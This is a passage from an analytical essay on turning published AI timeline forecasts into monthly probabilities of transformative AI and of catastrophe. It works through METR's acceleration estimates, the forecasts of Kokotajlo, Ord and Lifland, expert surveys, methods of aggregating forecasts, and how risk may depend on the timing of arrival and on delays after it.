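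Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times and its very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Employees using the best internal model guessed that they worked up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. The employees had given them little thought, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

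METR also identified reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central judgment. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the data on unreleased models don't.

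Suppose a forecaster arrived at 0.83% a month by assuming the old rate of progress. If progress across the industry doubled in speed, that figure would rise to 1.7%. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old speed would give 1.1% to 2.5%, and a monthly probability of catastrophe of 0.11% to 0.25%. A forecaster who already assumed in their median that AI would speed up research should change the monthly figure much less, because doubling it would count the same acceleration twice.

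Whether the speed keeps increasing depends on a feedback loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides it into three links. More capable AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the METR report greatly strengthens the case for the first link and modestly for the third. The second link could still fail, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and extra researchers, human or artificial, can't completely replace it. A twofold speed-up rules out the strictest form of this bottleneck, but a shortage of computing power could appear later.

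The loop affects the shape by changing the time between generations of models. Suppose transformative AI is five generations away and the next generation takes six months. If every generation takes that long, transformative AI arrives in month 30. If each takes 20% less time than the one before, it arrives in month 20. If a shortage of computing power makes each take 20% longer than the one before, it arrives around month 45.

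Feedback could also prevent the drop that Patel predicted. If AI can do much of the research before growth in computing power slows, better algorithms may make up for the missing hardware. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its view of the obstacles several times and lacked confidence in this conclusion.

### How large a jump would next month require?

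A forecaster can set a rough upper limit on near-term risk by estimating how much progress a catastrophe would require. One participant in a 2025 forum discussion assumed that an AI would need a time horizon of at least a work year, or 2,000 hours, to cause a catastrophe by itself. The best systems then had time horizons of about two hours, and that figure was doubling every six months. At that rate, the 1,000-fold increase to 2,000 hours would take ten doublings, or five years. Reaching 2,000 hours in six months would require progress ten times as fast.

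Such a jump has little precedent. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, may have been worth about a year of ordinary progress, and researchers took two years to turn it into large systems. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, may have brought five or more years of progress at once, but only in one narrow field. On this basis, the participant gave about a 3% chance that AI would reach the one-year horizon within six months, which averages 0.5% a month.

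The same calculation is less reassuring at the end of 2026. From a 40-hour horizon, a work year of 2,000 hours is only 5.6 doublings away, or about 20 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. Reaching it in six months would require progress a little over three times as fast, and AI has recently doubled the pace of progress at one company. On Naam's figures, which start from 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, a work year is almost 13 doublings away, or nearly four years even at the faster benchmark rate.

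The one-year requirement is doubtful. A commenter on the original argument thought that once an AI can work reliably for a month, task length might limit it no more than it limits people. His example of a catastrophe that might not need any single year-long task was coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a work month takes about two doublings, or just over seven months. In 2025, the need for a huge breakthrough was a strong reason for a low monthly figure. It is now a moderate reason, and it depends heavily on whether benchmark results carry over to real work.

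### Pauses and model releases

Even if the yearly chance is well founded, the chance may vary greatly from month to month. The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for all leading AI companies to slow down voluntarily after several hacking incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump did not.

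Suppose all developers stop work from month 13 to month 15. The effect on later months depends on whether they catch up afterwards, for example by installing new chips during the pause and then training larger models than they otherwise would have.

| Arrival probability, judged from today | No pause | Pause, then normal speed | Pause, then full catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of months 13–15 | 0.83% | 0% | 0% |
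| Each of months 16–18 | 0.83% | 0.83% | 1.67% |
| Each of months 19–60 | 0.83% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Total by month 60 | 50% | 47.5% | 50% |

Without catch-up, the pause delays every later arrival by three months and moves the median to month 63. With full catch-up, it moves 2.5 percentage points of probability from the pause to the next three months, doubling the monthly risk in those months. These figures don't include any effect the delay might have on AI safety. If only one company pauses, and it accounts for a third of the probability, the monthly figure for months 13 to 15 falls only to 0.56%. At least some catch-up is likely, because other research might continue while training stops.

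The timing of new models also makes the risk uneven from month to month. METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. If transformative AI can arrive only when a new model finishes training, and that happens every four months, the running example has 15 such moments in its first 60 months. Each has a 3.3% chance of arrival and a 0.33% chance of catastrophe, and both chances are zero in the months between. Someone outside the company who doesn't know the schedule should still use the average chance of arrival, 0.83% a month.

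Public release dates are a poor substitute for that schedule, because a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company before anyone outside knew it existed. Secrecy also affects how forecasters count quiet months. If companies keep new models to themselves for three months, the public can be sure only that transformative AI hadn't arrived three months ago. If the chance of arrival is 0.83% a month, there is a 2.5% chance that it has arrived since then.

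## Reading monthly probabilities out of published forecasts

Readers usually have to work out a monthly probability from a few dates and percentages in a published forecast. The result depends heavily on the forecast's starting date and on how the reader interpolates between the published numbers.

### Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting powerful AI soon. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord examined Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the end of that year. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

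Ord divided this forecast into US presidential terms. His post appeared on March 18, 2026, 34 months before the current term ends on January 20, 2029.

| Period | Chance of arrival, judged in March 2026 | Months | Average monthly arrival probability | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 34 | 0.82% | 0.96% |
| To January 2033 | 35% | 48 | 0.73% | 1.38% |
| To January 2037 | 13% | 48 | 0.27% | 0.90% |
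| Later or never | 24% | no limit | – | – |

The hazard column shows the constant monthly chance of arrival that would produce the forecast's total for each period, assuming no arrival before the period starts. Kokotajlo's figures give a 72% chance of no arrival before January 2029 and a 35% chance of arrival during the next term. If there has been no arrival by January 2029, the chance of one during that term is therefore 35/72, or 49%, which takes a hazard of 1.38% a month over 48 months.

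If transformative AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, as in the running example, the probability of catastrophe averages 0.082% a month, or about 1 in 1,200, until January 2029. Estimated from March 2026, the monthly probability is slightly lower for the following term. But if no such AI has arrived by January 2029, the monthly risk during that term is more than 40% higher than in the period before it.

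The forecast was probably made a little before Ord's post. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives December 2030 as Kokotajlo's median as of January 2026, which fits Ord's summary. Counting from mid-January leaves 36 months in the term and lowers the figures in the first row to 0.78% and 0.91%.

These averages don't show the peak, but the other published figures help to locate it. 27% of the probability falls before the end of 2028 and 50% before mid-December 2030, so 2029 and 2030 average nearly 12 percentage points each. 2028 must have at least as many to be the most likely year. That leaves at most about 15 points for the 21 and a half months between Ord's post and the start of 2028, or 0.71% a month. The 10th percentile falls in 2027, so those months must also contain at least 10 points, or 0.47% a month. The average catastrophe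 probability up to the end of 2027 is therefore between 0.047% and 0.071% a month, somewhat below the average for the whole term.

### Ord's own forecast

Ord's distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He also gives about a one in five chance of arrival within five years, so his forecast provides four points on the curve.

| Period, from March 2026 | Chance of arrival | Average monthly arrival probability | Average hazard |
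|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 years | 10% | 0.28% | 0.29% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 10% | 0.42% | 0.49% |
| Year 6 to mid-2038 | 30% | 0.34% | 0.54% |
| Mid-2038 to 2126 | 40% | 0.04% | 0.15% |

His monthly figure for the next three years is about a third of Kokotajlo's and gives a catastrophe probability of 0.028%, or about 1 in 3,600. Part of the gap comes from the forecasts' different milestones, since an AI that matches top experts at cognitive work might exist for some time before it doubles the pace of research.

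A lognormal curve through Ord's 10th percentile and median fits his forecast well over the next decade. It gives a 21% chance of transformative AI within five years, almost exactly his own figure. The curve fits badly in the tail, where it reaches 90% after about 50 years and his forecast takes 100.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

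### What three percentiles leave open

Many forecasters publish only a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile. Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, did this for the Automated Coder in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027, 50% by the middle of 2032 and 90% by 2085. Counted from the start of 2026, these dates are months 18, 78 and 708.

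The table uses two curves that match those three percentiles exactly. One keeps the hazard constant between percentiles, and the other is a lognormal with a width of 1.14 before the median and 1.72 after it.

| Arrival probability | Constant hazard between percentiles | Lognormal with two widths |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.58% | 0.007% |
| Year 1 | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Month 18 | 0.53% | 0.85% |
| Month 60 | 0.59% | 0.57% |
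| Month 120 | 0.11% | 0.19% |

The two curves give nearly the same probability for month 60, but their probabilities for month 1 differ by a factor of about 80. Neither month 1 figure comes from Lifland. His percentiles fix only the total probability for the first 18 months, so the probability for month 1 could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

Where a forecaster has published the whole curve, a reader can subtract the cumulative probability at one date from that at a later date, then divide by the number of months between them. The dates should be far apart to limit the effect of errors in reading the chart. If each reading is accurate to within half a percentage point, the difference could be wrong by a full point. That is more than the entire probability of a typical month, but spread over a year it is less than 0.1 points a month.

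### "10% this year"

*AI Risk timelines*, the forum post that proposed using the 10th percentile as the headline date, also claimed that this date had arrived, with a 10% chance of AGI in 2026. The figure came from a page that combines forecasts from Metaculus and two prediction markets, Manifold and Kalshi. The page's 80% interval for AGI started in 2027, and a note gave roughly a 10% chance of AGI before the lower bound. The poster took this to mean before 2027, and so during 2026.

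An 80% interval that leaves out equal probability at each end puts 10% before its lower bound, but a lower bound of "2027" could mean any date in that year. If the 10% is spread evenly from January 2026 and the bound is January 1, 2027, all of it falls in 2026, or 0.83% a month. If the bound is the middle of 2027, the 10% covers 18 months and 2026 gets 6.7%. If it is the end of 2027, 2026 gets 5%. Moving the date by a year can therefore halve the monthly estimate. The poster acknowledged that another forecast pointed to 2027 and replied that this made things only slightly less urgent, which may be right for someone deciding whether to campaign for a treaty.

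The claim also goes out of date during the year. Suppose the 10% was correct in January and the hazard is constant. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of September, the chance that it arrives before the year ends is 2.6%.

The commenter who objected to the post's definition of AGI also objected to the Metaculus criteria, which require one unified system to prevent developers from combining separate programs for each test. The commenter argued that a developer could still train an existing language model on exactly those tests, producing a single network that might be no better at anything else. The poster accepted this but pointed out that nobody seemed to have done it.

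Such a loophole most affects the early part of a combined forecast. Suppose a quarter of forecasters think a specially trained system would count and give a 31% chance by the end of the year, while the rest assume the system must be truly general and give 3%. The average is 10%, but a figure closer to 3% is more appropriate for assessing the risk from AI that can take over.

The commenter recommended forecasting automated AI research directly, although that is hard to define too. Another Metaculus question is about AI that can build other AI systems, and some people in its comment section think existing systems already qualify. A coding model can write a short standard script that trains a speech recogniser from scratch, but doing so does nothing to improve AI. The poster agreed that the most relevant test would be whether AI can do AI research as well as the best company researchers, but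 worried that humanity might have lost its chance to stop by the time anyone could confirm this.

Another commenter put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at far below 1 in 10,000. Spread over ten years, that is less than 0.0001% a month, about one ten-thousandth of the poster's figure. The commenter argued that most AI experts disagree with forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, and that the inputs to models such as the one behind *AI 2027* are largely guesses. Those are reasons to distrust a precise date, but they are far too weak to justify 99.99% confidence that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2035, and surveyed AI researchers don't share that confidence.

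### What a survey of experts implies for next month

The 2023 survey of AI researchers included a question about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the same question about every occupation. The two milestones are almost the same, but the answers were very different. The table uses the median answers Adamczewski reported for both questions.

| Question | Median answer | Average monthly chance over that period |
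|---|---|---|
| When will there be a 10% chance that machines can do every task? | In 5 years | 0.17% |
| How likely is that within 10 years? | 10% | 0.08% |
| When will there be a 10% chance that machines can do every occupation? | In 40 years | 0.02% |
| How likely is that within 10 years? | 0% | 0% |

Someone who wants to quote "the experts" on near-term risk could pick any of these four figures. In practice, people usually cite the date for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six of them gave only the date for tasks, 2047, and left out the date for occupations, 2116.

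Individual researchers also disagree widely. When Adamczewski combined the two milestones, the middle half of the researchers' estimates ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048. These figures come from curves fitted to the answers, since the survey didn't ask about that year.

### Why a group's median curve is nobody's forecast

Averaging the researchers' dates doesn't work, because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. The mean answer for a 10% chance of automating every occupation was about 508,000 years. Analysts therefore usually take the mean or median of the probabilities that people give for each date.

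The median can produce a monthly risk that no member of the group believes. Here are three invented forecasters.

| | Arrival by end of year 1 | Arrival by end of year 2 | Arrival in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 22% | 2% |
| Ben | 5% | 40% | 35% |
| Cleo | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Median curve | 5% | 22% | 17% |
| Mean curve | 8.7% | 21.3% | 12.7% |

The median curve matches Ben's forecast at the end of the first year and Ana's at the end of the second. Subtracting the first value from the second gives 17% for year 2, or 1.4% a month, although two of the three members think arrival that year is very unlikely and the third puts it at 35%. The mean curve is the better choice for monthly risk because its figure for any period is the average of the members' figures for that period, though it isn't any one member's forecast either.

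Adamczewski nevertheless used the median for his main result, though he said he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. His choice matters most in the near term, where a minority who expect AI soon can raise the mean a lot without moving the median. For every milestone he checked, the median curve started below the mean and later overtook it.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by | Average monthly chance up to the 20% date |
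|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 0.22% |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 0.06% |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 0.07% |

The mean has a weakness too, because it barely distinguishes small probabilities from tiny ones. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster gives 10% and another gives 1%, for a mean of 5.5%. If the second forecaster changes to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%. With the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, the same change lowers the result from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use that method on the survey because so many of the curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the whole result zero.

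The choice of average has a large effect on estimates for a single month, where individual figures can differ by a factor of hundreds. With the running example's median, the lognormal gives 0.002% for next month and the uniform distribution gives 0.83%. Their ordinary average is 0.42%, while their geometric mean is 0.04%. The lognormal's figure is so low mainly because the curve has to start from zero, so a geometric mean gives it too much weight.

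The survey's poorly fitting gamma curves create a similar problem for individual respondents. One curve's odds at the respondent's 10% point were off by a factor of 13, so it gave a stated 10% as either less than 1% or 59%. Such curves are too inaccurate to estimate a particular expert's near-term risk.

Ord suggests that a reader could do a lot worse than mixing the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economics-minded forecaster Ege Erdil made in 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. A mixture is the same as the mean curve, so whoever expects AI soonest dominates its near-term figures. Mixing Kokotajlo's 0.82% a month equally with Ord's 0.28% gives 0.55%, and three quarters of that comes from Kokotajlo. (Their milestones differ, so this is only a rough illustration.)

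### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes AI taking over its own development in 2027, and many readers took this as a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

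Newspapers later compared that most likely year, 2027, with a newer median, December 2030, and reported a large delay. Those dates are about three and a half years apart, but AI Futures Project shows Kokotajlo's median moving about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Several articles also attributed a date on the group's website to him, although it was based on Lifland's assumptions.

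Some forecasts use the date that their model produces when every input is set to its median, which may not be the median arrival date. Suppose AI requires two independent advances, each with a median of five years. Entering both medians gives an arrival in five years, but the chance that both advances have happened by then is 25%.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, gives both percentiles and a most likely scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Even if "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the first 25% is spread over only 24 months from January 2026, an average of 1.04% a month. The next 25% is spread over seven years, an average of 0.30% a month.

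His most likely scenario has AGI arriving in 2031. Given those percentiles, 2031 could be the single most likely year only if it had more than half of the probability for the seven years from 2028 to 2034. He probably means that 2031 fits the most typical course of events. His median is about four years later than the one Ord reported for Kokotajlo, yet his figure for the months up to the end of 2027 is higher, so ranking the two forecasts by median would reverse the order of their near-term risks.

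### How the forecasts have moved

A monthly probability can change because the forecaster moves the median or because time passes. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each percentage is 50% divided by the number of months to the median. A median given only as a year counts as the middle of that year.

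| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Average monthly chance until then | Lifland's median | Average monthly chance until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 1.19% | 2038 | 0.29% |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 1.28% | 2031 | 0.67% |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 0.85% | January 2035 | 0.46% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 1.28% | Mid-2033 | 0.57% |

Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. The time left until then fell from 54 months to 30, so the average monthly chance rose from 0.93% to 1.67%. Between April 2025 and April 2026, his median moved a year later, so the time left and the average monthly chance were the same at the end as at the start.

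The last row comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. Ord's figures by presidential term were therefore out of date within weeks. Kokotajlo's average monthly chance of AGI rose by half, which, with a conditional catastrophe risk of 10%, raised the monthly catastrophe probability from 0.085% to 0.128%.

Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main evidence was the growth of METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering that requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time.

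Forecasting communities have shifted their estimates much further. Ord cites an 80,000 Hours chart showing that, over five years, Metaculus's average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. If we treat those waits as medians, the average monthly chance of AGI arriving, over the months up to the median date, rose tenfold, from 0.08% to 0.8%.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made AI Futures Project's dates slightly earlier again and added a new way of estimating them. It uses "coding uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. In a simple version, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. The amount above one must then grow from 1 to 19:

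**log₂(19/1) = 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months = 21 months**

Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of about May 2028. The present uplift is the hardest input to estimate. METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 but thought its method underestimated the uplift, while employees at Anthropic reported an average of 4. A starting uplift of 1.2 extends the wait to 33 months, and a starting uplift of 4 shortens it to 13.

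This method, the time-horizon method and a third based on company revenue gave Kokotajlo basically the same date, which he found striking and which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the update says its authors may have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views.

The August forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group had earlier been unclear about this, and only some members had assumed it, so part of any change since April could come from the new condition.

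Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the update, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. With his inputs, the model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he considered too confident. Counting from August 2026, his own forecast averages 1.5% a month up to January 2030 and 0.33% a month over the next five years. A 25% chance of a slowdown that pushes the milestone past January 2030 would reduce the 60% to 45%, or 1.1% a month. Astral Codex Ten's percentiles need a similar correction because Alexander assumes no nuclear war and no international pause, yet gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes unstoppable.

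New evidence can also change how spread out a forecast is. AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should, on average, make its forecast for the Automated Coder more precise, but that the forecast might become less certain if arrival began to look later. Computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over a longer period. In that case, the monthly chance of arrival would fall by more than the change in the median suggests.

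## Turning arrival probability into catastrophe probability

So far, the running example has used the same 10% conditional risk for every arrival month and treated catastrophe as immediate on arrival. But the risk may depend on when transformative AI arrives, and catastrophe may come years after arrival.

### AI compared with other causes of death

In 2022 a pseudonymous 23-year-old man in the UK calculated in a forum post how likely AI was to kill him within 30 years. He took the probability of AGI arriving in each year from a spreadsheet by Ajeya Cotra and multiplied it by 7.9%, a figure from Joseph Carlsmith's report for the chance of an AI catastrophe given AGI. The yearly results added up to 3.7%. UK mortality tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying from other causes in the same period, so AI made up 3.7/(3.7 + 5.3), or 41%, of his risk of dying within 30 years. Spread evenly over 360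 months, the 3.7% is about 0.01% a month, or 1 in 9,700.

Both inputs are now out of date. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, as Stephen McAleese notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' AGI forecasts have since moved from mid-century towards the near term. A commenter on McAleese's post wrote that Carlsmith had more than doubled his estimate of the danger since first sharing his report.

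Newer arrival dates don't necessarily change the answer much. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the median expert on its panel saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI did arrive by then, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and, interpolating linearly, about 48% by 2056. Multiplying by 7.9% gives a 3.8% chance of catastrophe over 30 years, almost the same as the 2022 result. Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term gives 6.0% by January 2037. Part of the gap comes from the panel's demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical jobs, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

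The author acknowledged that the inputs may be too high, because most people who estimate these risks carefully already worry about them. He also noted that the 41% depends on the 30-year window, since over a long enough life the chance of dying from something else approaches 100%. But he thought both inputs were too low and preferred a 25% danger and a median of 2040, which would give a risk of more than 12.5% over the 30 years.

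Commenters also pointed out that Carlsmith's catastrophes include humanity losing control of its future, which need not kill anyone, and that the calculation left out other disasters. One commenter used a 0.39% annual chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that it would kill a given British person. Over 30 years, that gives a nearly 6% chance of dying in such a war, which would lower AI's share of early deaths from 41% to about 25%.

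Suicide and vehicle accidents each kill about 1 in 6,000 college-aged Americans a year. Another commenter thought it hard to put next year's AI risk much below that, given a 50% chance of AGI by 2045 and at least a 10% chance that it would be fatal. The commenter didn't say how the probability of arrival was distributed over time. Under a uniform distribution, next year's risk is about 1 in 460. Under a lognormal with the same median and σ = 1, it is about 1 in 12,000, half the risk from a vehicle accident.

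### Error ranges on a probability

One critic of the mortality calculation objected to comparing the two numbers, because mortality tables are based on real deaths, while the AI figure is a prediction of something that has never happened. If the 3.7% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, AI's share of early deaths could be anywhere from 6% to 87%. The author replied that using mortality tables also requires a doubtful assumption, that death rates will stay the same for 30 years. He also asked what a range around a probability would mean, since a probability already expresses uncertainty.

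*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Imagine a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, the share among the visible faces. But the chance could be as low as 1/6 if no hidden face has a star, or as high as 4/6 if all three do. Lohn calls the lower bound the Belief and the upper bound the Plausibility. The gap between them measures ignorance about the hidden faces.

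He applies this to a group of experts who put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25%. They might mean that the evidence supports extinction to a degree of 25% and survival to a degree of 75%. Or they might mean that it supports extinction to 0.1% and survival to 0.3%, with ignorance making up the remaining 99.6%. Both readings are consistent with a probability of 25%. Multiplying that by the running example's 0.83% monthly arrival probability gives a 0.21% monthly probability of catastrophe in either case.

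The mortality calculation needs a single probability to multiply by, but its critic is right that this number alone doesn't show how easily new evidence could change it. An estimate that rests almost entirely on ignorance may change tenfold after one good experiment, so it is worth stating the strength of the evidence for and against catastrophe next to the probability.

### Does an early arrival carry more danger?

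The mortality calculation used 7.9% for every year, with the caveat that the true danger would probably be substantially higher if AGI came soon, because researchers would have had less time to learn how to align it. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On those figures, the chance would be 46% for one built in 2026 and 36% for one built in 2036.

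He considered several reasons the decline might not be a straight line. Researchers may solve the easy problems first, so the danger would fall quickly and then level off. A growing field would speed up the decline. Work done close to arrival is also likely to be more useful, because researchers can test it on the kind of AI that will matter. He assumed these effects would roughly cancel out, and called the rate very uncertain.

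Extra years help only if safety research catches up with AI capabilities. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, some teams argued that AI safety was a growing field and that AI systems might help with it. Others replied, according to Hadshar, that the field was progressing more slowly than AI itself. Another reason to fear an early arrival is that governments would have had less time to write rules, inspect companies or agree with one another.

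A late arrival also has dangers. As hardware gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build a superintelligence, including small ones without safety teams. McAleese expects this to increase competition and make agreements harder to reach. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build a superintelligence. A war between great powers could also end the cooperation that a safe transition needs.

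Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to risks unrelated to AI, but these belong in a separate total because they don't raise the chance that AI causes a catastrophe once it arrives. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put the risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers at about 0.003% a year. He put the risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8% over the century, or 0.08% a year if spread evenly. Both are much smaller than the one percentage point a year he hoped to gain from alignment research, though he warned that the danger from new technologies could rise or come all at once.

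Opinions vary widely on how the danger changes with AGI's arrival date. One forum poll asked people how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of several periods. One participant's answers fell from 59% for arrival before 2025 to 14% for arrival after 2060. Another's fell only from 92% to 87%, and a third's rose from 28% to 63%.

A fourth participant gave both the danger and the arrival probabilities, which makes it possible to calculate monthly figures.

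| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Danger if it arrives then | Average monthly catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 0.08% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 0.13% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 0.05% |

The danger from AGI falls steadily the later it arrives, but the monthly risk of catastrophe is highest in the 2030s because this forecaster considered AGI most likely to arrive then. He thought extra time would help most if solving alignment took hard technical work, and little if alignment turned out to be easy. He was unsure whether more time would help if success depended on governments coordinating, since the companies leading the race by then might care less about safety.

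The risk also depends on why AGI arrives when it does. AGI might arrive in 2040 because governments spent ten years slowing it down and funding safety work, or because researchers got stuck until someone made an unexpected breakthrough. The danger is probably lower in the first case. A conditional catastrophe risk for 2040 averages over both cases, so a government can't use it to estimate how much a deliberate delay would reduce the risk.

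### A danger that falls from 20% to 5%

Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 120 months, and the probability that its arrival causes a catastrophe falls linearly from 20% in the first month to 5% in the last. The monthly arrival probability is always 0.83%, so the monthly catastrophe probability falls from 0.83% × 20% = 0.167% to 0.83% × 5% = 0.042%.

| Month | Danger if AI arrives then | Catastrophe probability, judged from today | Catastrophe probability that month, if nothing has arrived |
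|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.167% | 0.167% |
| 30 | 16.3% | 0.136% | 0.18% |
| 60 | 12.6% | 0.105% | 0.21% |
| 90 | 8.8% | 0.073% | 0.28% |
| 120 | 5% | 0.042% | 5% |

The total over ten years is 12.5%, and 8.1 percentage points of it fall in the first five years. Dividing the total evenly across 120 months gives 0.104% for next month, but the correct figure is 60% higher.

In the last two columns, the monthly risk as judged today falls to a quarter of its starting value, but the risk given that transformative AI has not yet arrived rises. It rises because the uniform distribution's hazard grows faster than the danger from arrival shrinks. With a constant hazard, both would fall, and the risk as judged today would drop from 0.23% in month 1 to 0.015% in month 120, about a sixteenth of its starting value.

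If the danger rose from 5% to 20% instead, the ten-year total would still be 12.5%, but next month's risk would be 0.042%. Two people who agree on every arrival date and on the total risk can therefore differ fourfold about next month. With McAleese's numbers, the starting level of roughly 50% matters far more than the slope, because the danger falls by only about a fifth in ten years.

### Adding a delay

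If a catastrophe can come some time after arrival, the risk in a given month depends on all the earlier months in which AI might have arrived. For each of those months, multiply the arrival probability by the danger and by the share of catastrophes that take exactly that long to happen. Then add up the results:

**M(t) = Σ a(s) × c(s) × d(t − s), for every month s from 1 to t**

M(t) is the probability of catastrophe in month t, a(s) is the probability of arrival in month s, and c(s) is the risk that an arrival in month s causes a catastrophe. If it does, d(t − s) is the chance that the catastrophe comes t − s months after the arrival. The sum is a convolution. If every catastrophe is immediate, d is 1 for a delay of zero and 0 for any other delay, so the formula reduces to M(t) = a(t) × c(t).

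Suppose that, in the uniform version of the running example with a constant danger of 10%, the catastrophe follows arrival by 0 to 24 months, with every delay equally likely. A catastrophe in month 12 would then follow an arrival in that month or in the 24 months before it. About half of those months are already past, and the example assumes that nothing arrived in them. The catastrophe probability in month 12 is therefore about 0.04%, half the 0.083% that it reaches from month 25 onwards.

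The probability of catastrophe next month falls much further, to 0.0017%, or about 1 in 58,000. The total for the first year falls from 1% to 0.25%, and the total for the first five years from 5% to 4%. The forecast also extends beyond ten years, because an AI that arrives in month 120 could cause a catastrophe as late as month 144.

Once people know that transformative AI has arrived, the monthly risk of catastrophe rises to about 0.42%, because the whole 10% risk is spread over the next 24 months. This is five times the highest monthly risk in the forecast made before arrival.

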